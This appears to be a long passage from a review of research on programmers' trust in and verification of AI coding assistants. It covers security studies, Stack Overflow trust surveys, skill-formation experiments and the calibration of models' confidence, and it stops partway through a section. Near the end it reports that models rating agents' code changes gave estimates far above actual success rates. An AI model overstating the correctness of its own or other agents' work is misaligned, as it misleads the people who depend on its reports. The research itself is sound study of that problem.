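When an assistant runs tests itself, it removes the errors that are easiest to find. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a project written entirely by Claude and found that on 15 of the 105 occasions when Claude wrote code, it introduced an error that it corrected before committing the change. Only four of the errors were in the program's own code. Eight were in the tests, and the other three were tests Claude had failed to update. The count covers one project and excludes errors that nobody found.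 But it suggests that reviewers of finished code will mostly be looking for faults that the tests didn't catch, and that they can't assume the tests are correct.

Finally, careful reading is slow. The students who judged puzzle solutions took about nine minutes on a program that a model can write in seconds, and before the extra training they still approved 30% of the wrong ones. If a function would take ten minutes to write by hand, a nine-minute check uses up nearly all the time the assistant saved. To keep that saving, a programmer has to check less thoroughly, and she can't tell from the code whether it needs the fuller check.

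### When a test reveals the fault

Programmers do better once they know that the code is wrong. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C course. The students described a program in English, and a model wrote it. If the program was correct, the system secretly added a small bug, such as a sorting loop that began in the wrong place, and showed the student the faulty version along with a test it failed. If the model had already made a mistake, usually because the student's description was unclear, the system left the program unchanged.

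Students more often edited the code directly when the system had planted the bug, and more often rewrote their description when the model had made the mistake. They didn't know which kind of bug they had, so they seem to have responded sensibly to what they saw. Their next attempt was more likely to succeed after a planted bug, but those bugs were easier to repair because the rest of the program was correct. The students had also been warned to expect mistakes, and asking for a new program seldom helped because the system usually planted a bug in that one too.

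Programmers don't always think carefully after a suggestion fails a check. In the experiment in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers used a verifier, a tool that tries to prove that a program meets its specification. When a fix from the AI failed, some submitted small variations in the hope that one would pass, without working out the logic. For one of the hardest bugs, the AI gave a participant several possible fixes, one of which was correct. The participant tried them one at a time and gave up before reaching the correct one.

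## Do programmers trust the tools too much or too little?

Programmers trust the tools both too much and too little. In the assertion experiment, they approved half of the wrong assertions and rejected a quarter of the right ones. In ordinary work, programmers also have to decide whether to check a suggestion at all, so their opinion of the tool matters more. Security is a good place to look for misplaced trust, because insecure code usually runs well until somebody attacks it.

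### Insecure code and confident authors

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people five short programming tasks, each with a security pitfall. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. Thirty-three had an assistant built on Codex, which gave answers in a separate window that they could copy code from, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web, had up to two hours, and knew that the problems concerned security.

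One task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. A participant asked the assistant for this and used the function it produced, which checks whether the file's path begins with `/safedir`. The function correctly opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and refuses `/private/payroll.txt`. But `..` in a path means "go up one folder", so the function also opens `/safedir/../private/payroll.txt`, which begins with `/safedir` but leads to the payroll file. A secure function has to work out where the path leads before checking it.

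| Task | Fully secure with AI | Fully secure without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

Across all five tasks, 19% of the AI users' answers were fully secure, compared with 31% of the answers from people without AI. The comparison group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for seven percentage points of its result. On the signing task, one of the 33 AI users wrote fully secure code, compared with three of the 14 people without AI. The researchers report a p-value of 0.039 for that difference, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives 0.07.

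When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and allowed for each person's experience, student status and security training, the difference in security between AI users and the others had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. No single task met the stricter cut-offs they had set to account for running several tests. They also write that 36% of AI users and 7% of the others left their database code open to attack (p = 0.041), but their results table gives the second figure as 21%, and the gap between 36% and 21% could easily be chance. The abstract's statement that AI users wrote "significantly less secure code" is therefore too strong, though the evidence leans that way.

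On every task, including the four on which they did worse, participants who used the AI assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than those who did not. AI users whose code was insecure also trusted the assistant more than those whose code was secure, with average trust ratings of 4.0 versus 1.5 on the folder task and 3.53 versus 1.0 on the signing task.

The lower ratings come from only four people on the folder task and one on the signing task. They also don't show that distrust makes code safer, because someone who already knows how a path can escape from a folder will probably both distrust the assistant's version and write a better one. On the encryption task, participants with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 22% for those without it. On the signing task, the two groups copied about the same share.

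Some participants put off checking. One, unsure what kind of key the task needed, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now." Another, more careful participant got signing code from the assistant that was insecure and failed to load a library it needed. The participant identified the loading problem from the error messages, fixed it, wrote tests, and submitted the code when it passed. The tests showed that the function signed messages, but they couldn't show that the signatures were secure, because testing for that requires knowing what makes a signature insecure.

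### A smaller effect in C

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar experiment with much less worrying results. The researchers asked 58 people, nearly all students, to write a shopping-list program in C with eleven functions for tasks such as adding, removing and swapping items. About half got suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. Participants worked on their own computers and had two weeks. Three of the researchers then read every program together, without knowing who had used AI, and marked the security faults.

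The students with AI had fewer faults per line of code on average. For severe faults in functions that passed the basic tests, their average was 22% lower. These differences were small compared with the variation between students, so Sandoval and colleagues tested whether they could at least rule out that AI raised the fault rate by more than 10%. Medical researchers use this kind of test to show that a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable limit. Sandoval and colleagues could rule out an increase that large for severe faults in functions that compiled, meaning that the computer could turn them into a working program (p = 0.04). They narrowly failed to rule it out for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06).

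The researchers chose the 10% limit in advance. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) misreads it as a measured result, saying that the assistant caused "only 10% more security bugs".

Counting the same faults per compiling function slightly favours the students who worked without AI, who had 2.09 severe faults per function compared with 2.21 for the students with AI. The students with AI also finished more functions, so they handed in more severe faults altogether, 451 compared with 290. The rate per line is a fair way to compare how carefully people work, but a company that has to keep the finished program secure would care more about the total.

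### Why the two experiments differ

The shopping list was hard to write safely with or without AI. C programmers must manage memory themselves, and even students without AI averaged about two severe faults per working function, so an assistant had little room to make the code worse. In the tasks set by Perry and colleagues, by contrast, security often depended on one choice, such as which encryption library to use. The assistant tended to choose libraries whose documentation warned that they were insecure. Someone searching the web might have seen the warning, and Perry and colleagues suspect that people with the assistant searched less.

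The programming language matters too. The only C task in the experiment by Perry and colleagues was also the only one on which AI users did no worse, so the two studies roughly agree where they overlap. But that task provides little evidence about the danger of copying the assistant's code, because the assistant kept answering in JavaScript or Go and nobody used its output directly.

The assistants also did different amounts of the work. Perry's participants could ask for a whole solution and paste it in. Sandoval's students saw short suggestions while typing and wrote 60% of the code themselves. Those hand-written lines contained 63% of the faults, so they were about as faulty as the assistant's lines. Taking suggestions changes little when the assistant's code is of the same standard as the user's, but when a suggestion involves a specialist decision that the user can't judge, the result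 depends on the assistant.

Both experiments used models from 2022. A 2023 replication of an earlier test, cited in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 37% to 27%. Those percentages cover suggestions before a programmer has accepted or changed them, but the drop shows why the old fault rates can't be applied to the assistants of 2026. Misplaced confidence may outlast the faults, since it also appeared in the assertion experiment, published in 2026.

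### What programmers say about trust

In surveys, programmers do not report trusting AI too much. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, with only 3% trusting it highly, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Yet 84% were using the tools or planning to. In a 2025 survey of 1,095 developers by the makers of Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% distrusted its output.

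A year later, Stack Overflow announced that trust had soared, with more than 87% having "some level of trust in AI's outputs", up from 31%. The two figures don't measure the same thing. The 2025 question offered a scale from high distrust to high trust. The 2026 question offered a list of conditions:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
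| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's 2026 figure of 87% for respondents who trust AI is the sum of the four answers that begin with "I trust it". A programmer who chose "somewhat distrust" in 2025 could truthfully choose "low-risk tasks only" in 2026 without having changed her mind, and Stack Overflow would then count her as someone who trusts AI. Someone who distrusts AI could also say they trust output they can easily verify, because they can check it themselves. The 2026 list has no neutral answer, although about a fifth of the 2025 respondents neither trusted nor distrusted AI.

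How much trust appears to have changed depends on which answers count as trust. If only the two "many tasks" answers count, trust fell from 33% to 23%. Including those who trust what they can verify makes the figure 71%, and also including the low-risk answer makes it 87%.

The starting figure of 31% is also doubtful. For 2025, Stack Overflow had published trust figures of 33% and, in *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), 29%. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) does give 31%, but as the share who *distrusted* AI output in 2024. Someone may have copied the wrong number, or calculated trust for a different group of respondents.

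Stack Overflow's question about attitudes to AI allows a better comparison because it kept its scale from favourable to unfavourable. *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 59.7% were positive and 20.4% negative in 2025. In 2026, 62% were positive and 21.5% negative. People can like a tool they don't trust, so this doesn't settle the matter, but it would be odd for trust to nearly triple while attitudes hardly changed.

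The fall in trust between 2024 and 2025 is also uncertain, because Stack Overflow says the 2025 question introduced a neutral option that shifted some answers. But a neutral option should draw people away from both trust and distrust, and distrust rose from 31% to 46%, so programmers probably did become warier that year, unless different kinds of people answered. That is possible because, as Our World in Data points out, the respondents aren't a random sample, and frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

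Survey answers about trust also depend on more than the tools' accuracy. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany, though the same products were sold in all three countries. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 20% of the most experienced developers highly distrusted AI.

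### Distrusting a tool while accepting its code

Programmers can say they distrust AI and still accept its suggestions without contradicting themselves. Survey questions are usually about the tool in general, whereas a programmer at work judges one piece of code at a time. Suppose each suggestion is 95% likely to be right, and she accepts 20 of them in an afternoon. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. She can reasonably accept each suggestion because it is probably right, and still report that she somewhat distrusts the tool because the finished program probably contains a mistake.

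Programmers who judge many suggestions also have many chances to let a fault in. Sandoval and colleagues traced one common fault, in which the program stores the address of an item's name instead of copying the name. If another part of the program later frees that memory, the address is no longer valid. The fault first appeared in a suggestion in 17 of the 24 AI users' programs that contained it. One student saw it in 69 suggestions and accepted only five of them, but the finished program still had the fault in four places.

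The effort of checking and the harm from not checking also come at different times. Checking a suggestion takes a minute now, while other work is waiting. Skipping the check saves that minute, and in the example above nothing bad follows 19 times out of 20. On the twentieth, the fault may turn up weeks later, when the programmer no longer connects it with the skipped check, or a colleague may have to deal with it. So evidence that skipping checks works reaches her sooner and more often than evidence that it doesn't.

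Answers from 868 scientists who write their own programs fit this explanation. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) found that the best predictor of how productive they felt with AI was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once. Those who made little use of practices such as testing and code review also tended to feel more productive. The researchers suggest that these scientists may judge their productivity by how much code they generate and give less thought to whether it is right. Another possible explanation is that inexperienced programmers do gain more from AI, but the survey had no measure of speed or correctness that could separate the two.

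Programmers' stated trust is still somewhat related to their behaviour. Developers who trust generative AI use it more, according to Google's *Fostering Developers' Trust in AI*. Their caution also shows in which tasks they use it for. Stack Overflow reports that in the 2026 survey, 67% of those who develop with AI mainly used it to write code in areas they knew, and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. A programmer's general opinion of an assistant can guide her occasional, deliberate choices about which jobs to give it, but is much less help in judging each of the many suggestions she sees in a day.

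### Second thoughts

Programmers don't always keep the suggestions they accept. In *Trust dynamics in AI-assisted development*, Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 developers about what makes a suggestion trustworthy and then watched ten at work. The developers often changed their minds and ultimately kept only 52% of the original suggestions.

The missing 48% may include suggestions that programmers turned down at once, so it isn't necessarily the share of accepted code that they later removed. A record of what stayed in the program also doesn't show whether a removed suggestion was faulty or good, so we can't tell whether programmers were correcting over-reliance or relying on the tool too little.

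Sabouri and colleagues found that the developers mostly judged suggestions by whether they could understand them and whether they seemed correct. It is sensible to want code that is easy to understand when one has to maintain it, but this preference can lead programmers to trust bad code too much and good code too little. The folder check that looks only at the start of a path is easy to understand but insecure. A version that works out where the path leads is harder to follow, so a programmer in a hurry might prefer the insecure one.

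### Good code rejected

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, probably because it doesn't cause security breaches and because a programmer who rewrites a correct function never learns that the rewrite was unnecessary.

The clearest evidence of too little trust comes from the judging experiments, in which people rejected a quarter or more of the correct code. The students who judged puzzle solutions for Wen and colleagues earned more for correct verdicts, so they had no reason to be too strict. Records of ordinary work are harder to interpret. In METR's first trial, programmers rejected most of the code generations, but nobody checked how many of the rejected ones would have worked.

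Sandoval and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They had Codex write the shopping-list program 30 times with no human help. Software asked for one function at a time, tried again up to ten times if the code didn't compile, and accepted the first version that did, without anyone reading it. On the basic tests these programs did slightly worse than those written by students with AI, and on a larger set of tests they did slightly better.

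The researchers checked the security of five of the unsupervised programs, written by the model the students had used. These programs had 2.02 severe faults per function that compiled, compared with 2.21 in the students' programs. Among functions that passed the basic tests, the unsupervised code had more faults, 2.39 per function compared with 2.24. Five programs are too few to show which code was safer. But the students had read, rejected and edited suggestions and typed most of the code by hand, and their programs were not clearly more secure than code nobody had looked at. At least some of that effort must have gone into replacing suggestions with code that was no better.

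Rewriting the assistant's code seems to have helped in the experiment by Perry and colleagues, where 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from the most similar code the assistant had produced. The participants who made those changes may have known what was wrong with the code, whereas Sandoval's students apparently didn't, since the lines they wrote themselves were as faulty as the assistant's.

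Whether suspicion saves time also depends on how good the tool is. Suppose a programmer misjudges code at the rates found in the assertion experiment, and loses five minutes when she needlessly rewrites a good piece of code and an hour when she misses a fault. If 90 of 100 pieces are right, she catches about five faults, which saves five hours, and rewrites 23 good pieces, which takes nearly two. If 99 are right and her error rates stay the same, she catches the one fault only about half the time, for an average saving of half an hour, and still spends over two hours rewriting good code.

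By that reckoning, a habit that saved time with the Copilot of 2022 could waste time with a much more accurate assistant. But the result depends heavily on how much time a fault takes up. If it takes up ten hours instead of one, as a security hole easily might, the same suspicious programmer saves about five hours on average even when 99 pieces in 100 are right. A programmer who accepts an assistant's page layout at a glance and rewrites half of its password code may be relying on it about the right amount in both cases.

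## Does practice bring expectations into line?

Practice should help programmers learn which of an assistant's suggestions need a close check, but it corrects their beliefs only if they find out when they were wrong. They often don't, because faults can surface late and they never see how long a task would have taken by hand.

Programmers' tools also change quickly, so what they learn about one assistant's weak spots may be wrong for the next. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. In those six months, 82% changed which assistants they used, and the average number per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9.

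METR's first trial showed no clear learning effect. Another way to look for learning is to ask the same people about the tools before and after they use them.

### Three weeks with Copilot

Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Dear Diary*, ran a randomized trial at a large software company before Copilot was in wide use there. They took engineers with little or no experience of Copilot, gave half of them access for three weeks and asked the other half to avoid AI tools. Both groups rated the same statements at the start and at the end. The averages for the Copilot group, on a five-point scale, were:

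| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I like using AI coding tools | 2.72 | 3.61 |
| AI coding tools are useful | 2.93 | 3.51 |
| AI coding tools generate correct code | 2.71 | 3.00 |

The first two rises were statistically significant, and the third narrowly missed (p = 0.051). Trust in the tools didn't change significantly.

These engineers enjoyed Copilot more than they had expected to. Many had been relying on hearsay, and 12% of the reasons people gave for not having tried it were that it probably wouldn't work well. The opening survey, which included some regular users, fits the same pattern. Of respondents with experience of AI tools, 86% called them useful, compared with 44% of the rest, but only about a fifth of each group trusted the code.

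Although the study was randomized, the table compares the Copilot group with its own earlier answers, not with the control group. This weakens the evidence, because ratings can change for reasons other than Copilot. For example, agreement with "I possess a unique set of technical skills" rose from 4.22 to 4.46 in the Copilot group, but also from 4.23 to 4.46 in the control group. Butler and colleagues also excluded people who hadn't followed their instructions, including the roughly one quarter of the Copilot group who said they never used AI and may have been the least enthusiastic. Only 35 people remained in the Copilot group.

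The company's records showed no significant change in pull requests, code changes or time spent on development, though the researchers thought their sample might be too small to detect one. So the engineers came to see Copilot as more useful without a measured gain to explain it. It's hard to say whether their steady trust was justified, because nobody checked how often the code they accepted was right.

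Trust can also rise when programmers learn what an assistant can do, even if they don't learn how often it is wrong. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students who trusted Copilot more after a short exercise said this was because they had learned about its features and that it takes the surrounding code into account.

### Six months later, the same answer about speed

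In both of Vella and Blincoe's surveys, 84% of respondents said AI had improved their productivity. Of the 95 people who answered twice, 77% gave the same rating both times, 14% gave a lower one the second time, and 9% gave a higher one. Nobody moved to a negative rating.

The same people changed their minds much more about what the work was like. Ninety-four of them twice rated AI's effect on feedback (how quickly they get information about their work and act on it), mental effort, and their ability to concentrate without interruption. Only 9% gave the same three ratings both times. The feedback rating improved from 3.73 to 3.95 out of 5. The ratings got worse for mental effort (3.74 to 3.60) and concentration (3.54 to 3.36), though both changes could be due to chance. The share who said AI had made at least one of the three worse rose from 14% to 27%, or about 12 more people.

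Changes in these ratings had no clear connection with changes in the productivity rating, though one would expect a programmer who now finds it harder to concentrate to wonder whether she is still working faster. Perhaps better models made up for the extra interruptions. People may also have revised their estimates without changing their answers, since "somewhat better" could mean 5% or 50%. And the survey leaves out anyone who had given up on AI by April. It shows that six months of use seldom changed the minds of the 84%, but without timings it can't show whether they were right.

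The programmers did learn something about the code. The share who named maintainability (how easily people can understand and change the code later) as their main concern rose from 3% in October to 19% in April. The timing makes sense, since programmers discover this kind of problem when they come back to generated code after a few months.

Some engineers became more cautious over time, and others became less so. One recalled having been "overconfident in the output" when an assistant got some templates completely wrong. Another said in April that six months earlier they had used the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking". Less checking is reasonable if the tools have improved enough, but it could also result from a run of good luck.

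### Four engineers and a clock

In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) collected both opinions and task times from the four engineers who program industrial robots at AKE Technologies. Customers' code had to stay on the company's own server, so the engineers used the agent Claude Code with an openly available model, GPT-OSS 120B. On each of two days, eight weeks apart, they did three tasks with the agent and three without it. On the second day, they swapped which types of task they did with the agent.

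With the agent, they finished 3 of 12 tasks within the time limit on the first day and 1 of 9 on the second, when one engineer was absent. Without it, they finished 9 of 12 and 5 of 9. Their average agreement with five statements, where 5 means "strongly agree", changed as follows:

| Statement | Before the first day | After the second day |
|---|---|---|
| I want to use AI in my work | 4.5 | 4.33 |
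| AI speeds up development | 3.5 | 3.33 |
| AI understands the tasks correctly | 3.25 | 2.0 |
| AI keeps to the company's programming standards | 3.0 | 1.67 |
| AI leads to better results | 2.5 | 1.67 |

The engineers' opinion of the agent's work fell sharply, but their opinion of its speed hardly changed, even though they had finished 14 of 21 tasks without the agent and only 4 of 21 with it. One engineer's agreement that AI speeds up development rose from 4 to 5 after the first day, although that engineer had finished all three tasks without the agent that day and only one of the three with it.

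One possible explanation for this odd result is that the tasks with and without the agent were different, so an engineer who ran out of time could blame the task. A wrongly renamed variable is much harder to blame on the task. The agent also did well on one highly repetitive task, and people may have remembered that.

Four people are far too few for the averages to mean much, and the engineer who missed the second day had been the least favourable after the first, which raises the second day's averages. Among the other three, average agreement with the statement about speed fell from 3.67 to 3.33 between the two days, so seeing how long the tasks took may have begun to change their minds. Fares and Herbold also reconfigured the agent between the days to consult the robot language's manual automatically, so practice wasn't the only thing that changed.

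On the second day, the engineers still asked the agent to make every change, even adding or removing a comma. Each time, it regenerated large parts of the code and drifted away from versions that had been right. Experience with AI seemed to help more than experience with robots. The engineers completed four tasks with the agent. The only one who used AI almost daily finished two of them, the engineer with 14 years of robot programming finished one, and a colleague with 10 years who rarely or never used AI finished none.

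Both studies suggest that programmers who use AI tools correct their beliefs about code quality more readily than their beliefs about speed, which they have nothing to compare against. If so, forecasts based on how fast the work feels, like those METR collected for 2027, may repeat today's errors.

Keeping records might help bring developers' expectations into line. For *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026), 22 developers at the software company SAP spent three ordinary working days noting when each task began and ended, whether they used AI and how much it helped. The researchers report that taking part made the developers more aware and deliberate in their use of AI, but this doesn't show that the developers' estimates became more accurate.

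### Students who finish without understanding

Beginners seldom have the right code in mind to compare a suggestion with. *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* followed 19 students who used Copilot for the first time at the end of their first programming course. Thirteen accepted code and then deleted it without changing it. Some adapted and deleted one suggestion after another without getting closer to a solution, which the researchers call "drifting". One student accepted many suggestions that didn't help, yet said that Copilot seemed to be "generating what I'm thinking".

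More familiarity with the tool doesn't necessarily correct mistaken expectations. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) observed 21 students whose professor had encouraged them to install Copilot on the first day of the course and had often discussed its mistakes in class. The students had 35 minutes to write a program that reads a series of numbers and reports whether more of them were positive or negative. They could use Copilot and ChatGPT, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

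All but one of the students finished. The researchers judged that ten had struggled, and nine of those ten produced a working program with AI. Most of the ten seemed to think they understood more than they did. One student described using ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver", then copied its code, asked the researcher how a loop stops, and passed every test. Another said ChatGPT had helped validate their own solution, though they had taken it from ChatGPT.

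In an earlier study, 31 students attempted the same problem without AI. Eleven failed, and all eleven knew they couldn't solve it. They could tell they were missing something because they hadn't finished, whereas the students with AI got a message that their program had passed.

The stronger students used the same tools and finished quickly. One took five minutes, comparing Copilot's suggestions with the problem before accepting them. Students who showed no signs of struggling accepted 24.5% of Copilot's suggestions on average, compared with 34.1% for the others. Prather and colleagues credit the faster students with "negative expertise", the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for knowing what doesn't work.

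The researchers interpreted what the students did and said as signs of an inflated sense of their own ability, but nobody tested the students' understanding afterwards. Not all students overestimate themselves. Those who built a tic-tac-toe variant with an agent knew that they understood their code less well.

### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested programmers' understanding. They had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, and randomly gave half of them a chat assistant. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and could write correct code for both. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the concepts behind Trio.

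The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. By either figure, the AI group scored about a quarter lower, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

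Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. At every level of experience, people without AI did better on average, so programming experience doesn't seem to keep AI users from doing worse with a library that is new to them.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people with the assistant had less practice at it. The median participant ran into one error with AI and three without. In Trio, for example, `await trio.sleep(1)` makes a task pause for a second. If the programmer leaves out `await`, the task doesn't pause, and Python gives a warning. A programmer whose assistant always includes `await` never has to learn what it is for, while one working alone may well learn by making this mistake and seeing the warning.

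The AI group used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of its members into six patterns by watching their screen recordings:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
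| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows learned about as much as those who worked without AI, or more. Repeatedly having the assistant fix the code was the worst choice for both speed and learning. Copying the assistant's code by hand took longer than pasting it but didn't noticeably raise quiz scores, so thinking about the code probably mattered more than typing it.

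The groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked good questions may already have been better at picking up new ideas. Random assignment shows that access to the assistant lowered scores on average, but it doesn't show that a person who had the assistant write everything would have scored 65% by asking about concepts instead. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered a month later.

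Participants with AI reported less learning than the others did, and some regretted having been "lazy". Unlike the struggling students, they seem to have known they had missed something. But they said so after the quiz had shown them what they didn't know, and programmers rarely get such a test at work.

### Checking code one never learned to write

Junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study, mostly said that learning with AI is shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors now ask AI instead of senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. This saves the seniors time but gives them fewer chances to notice what a junior has misunderstood.

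A manager can't easily spot the problem from the work. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) points out that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output even if one used AI to support practice and the other to avoid it. Yao followed 10,419 people on a competitive programming site, and the results suggest that AI-free in-person contests help tell the two apart. Records of AI use at work don't easily reveal the problem either, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), because they mostly show people applying skills they already have. The paper also says that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

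Even so, the Trio experiment shows how relying on an assistant could make a programmer worse at checking its code. Someone who learned Trio by having AI write all the code is less likely to notice a missing `await` in a program she reviews.

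## Can an assistant show its user where to doubt it?

A programmer who wouldn't notice a missing `await` might still check the line if the assistant marked it as doubtful. Careful reading is slow, so it would help to know which few lines need it most. Vaithilingam and colleagues suggested this kind of highlighting in 2022. It can work only if the assistant marks faulty code more often than correct code, and if programmers respond sensibly to the marks.

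### Calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. An assistant is well calibrated if 70% of the suggestions it offers with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort suggestions into bands by confidence, find the distance in each band between the average confidence and the share that are right, and average those distances, with larger bands counting for more:

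ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of suggestions in band b and N is the total number. Suppose an assistant offers 100 suggestions at 0.9 confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 55 are right. The distances between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05, and each band holds half the suggestions, so the error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125.

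A low ECE doesn't make the confidence figures useful. In this example, 125 of the 200 suggestions are right. An assistant that gave every suggestion 62.5% confidence would have an ECE of zero, but its user couldn't tell which to check. Researchers therefore also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A skill score compares the assistant's Brier score with that of the constant 62.5%. It is 1 for a perfect tool and 0 for one that only matches the constant. The assistant in the example gets about −0.07, slightly worse than the constant, even though its more confident suggestions are right more often.

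### Why token probabilities mislead

The probability a model gives a token measures how expected the token is, not whether it is correct, so highlighting low-probability tokens can mislead users about where to look for errors. When a model names a new variable, it might choose `total`, `count`, `result` or a dozen other names. Each has a low probability, though any of them would work. Conversely, the faulty leap-year rule `year % 4 == 0` consists of tokens that very often appear together, so it could go unhighlighted.

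Multiplying the probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If a line has ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the product is 0.35, which is the chance that the model would write exactly that line. Many of the other lines it might have written could work just as well.

Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, tested Codex, GPT-3.5 and a smaller model, CodeGen2. Codex was well calibrated at predicting the next token, the task it was trained on, but less so at predicting whether code would pass its tests. Only 52% of completed lines with an average token probability above 90% passed. Across the tasks and models, confidence measures based on token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 to 0.73. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number was often no better.

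One remedy is to rescale the assistant's confidence figures using past results, so that "90%" becomes, say, "55%". This reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.32 to 0.03, but partly by moving the figures towards the overall success rate. Giving that same rate for every suggestion would not show the user which ones to doubt. The best skill score after rescaling was only 0.15. Rescaling fitted to single lines also failed on whole functions, where the ECE was 0.54, compared with 0.08 for rescaling fitted to functions.

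### Newer models

The problem persists in more recent models. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* tested 17 measures of uncertainty on programs from four small open models. It scored each measure by how often the measure rated a randomly chosen failing program as more uncertain than a randomly chosen passing one. Guessing would score 50%. The best measure for each model and problem set scored only 60% to 70%, and which measure was best varied across models and problem sets.

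Programmers need to know which lines to doubt as well as which programs. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) had stronger models repair GPT-4o's faulty programs with as few changes as possible, and counted the changed lines as wrong. As estimates of whether each line was correct, GPT-4o's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.29. Gros and Devanbu then trained a small classifier on such repairs, using the internal state of a much smaller model that had processed the code. The classifier had an ECE of 0.05 and a skill score of 0.17. Its skill score fell to 0.06 when it was trained on other kinds of problem and tested on functions from real GitHub projects, which are closer to what an assistant would handle.

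Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three leading models of the time to review finished changes to real software and estimate the chance that each was correct. The changes came from agents running on the same models, which had attempted 100 tasks:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
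| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also distinguished poorly between good and bad changes, with a success rate of 51% to 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate made the estimates more realistic. In one case, a change that added a missing field to a list failed. The ordinary review had given it 85%, while the bug-hunting review gave it 25% after finding that a later step would still leave the field out.

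For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the bug hunt lowered the estimates for correct and incorrect changes almost equally, by 11 and 12 percentage points. A programmer could get the same benefit by subtracting a fixed amount from the estimates herself. The estimates from Claude and Gemini fell more for the incorrect changes, but those differences could be due to chance.

Most research of this kind tests whether code works. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out that such research seldom tests whether a model's confidence reliably indicates that its code is secure.

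### Which tokens to highlight

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether highlights help programmers. The 30 participants worked at a large technology company. Half had used Python for more than five years, and 16 had never used an AI completion tool. Each participant repaired three short programs that Codex had written, with ten minutes per program.

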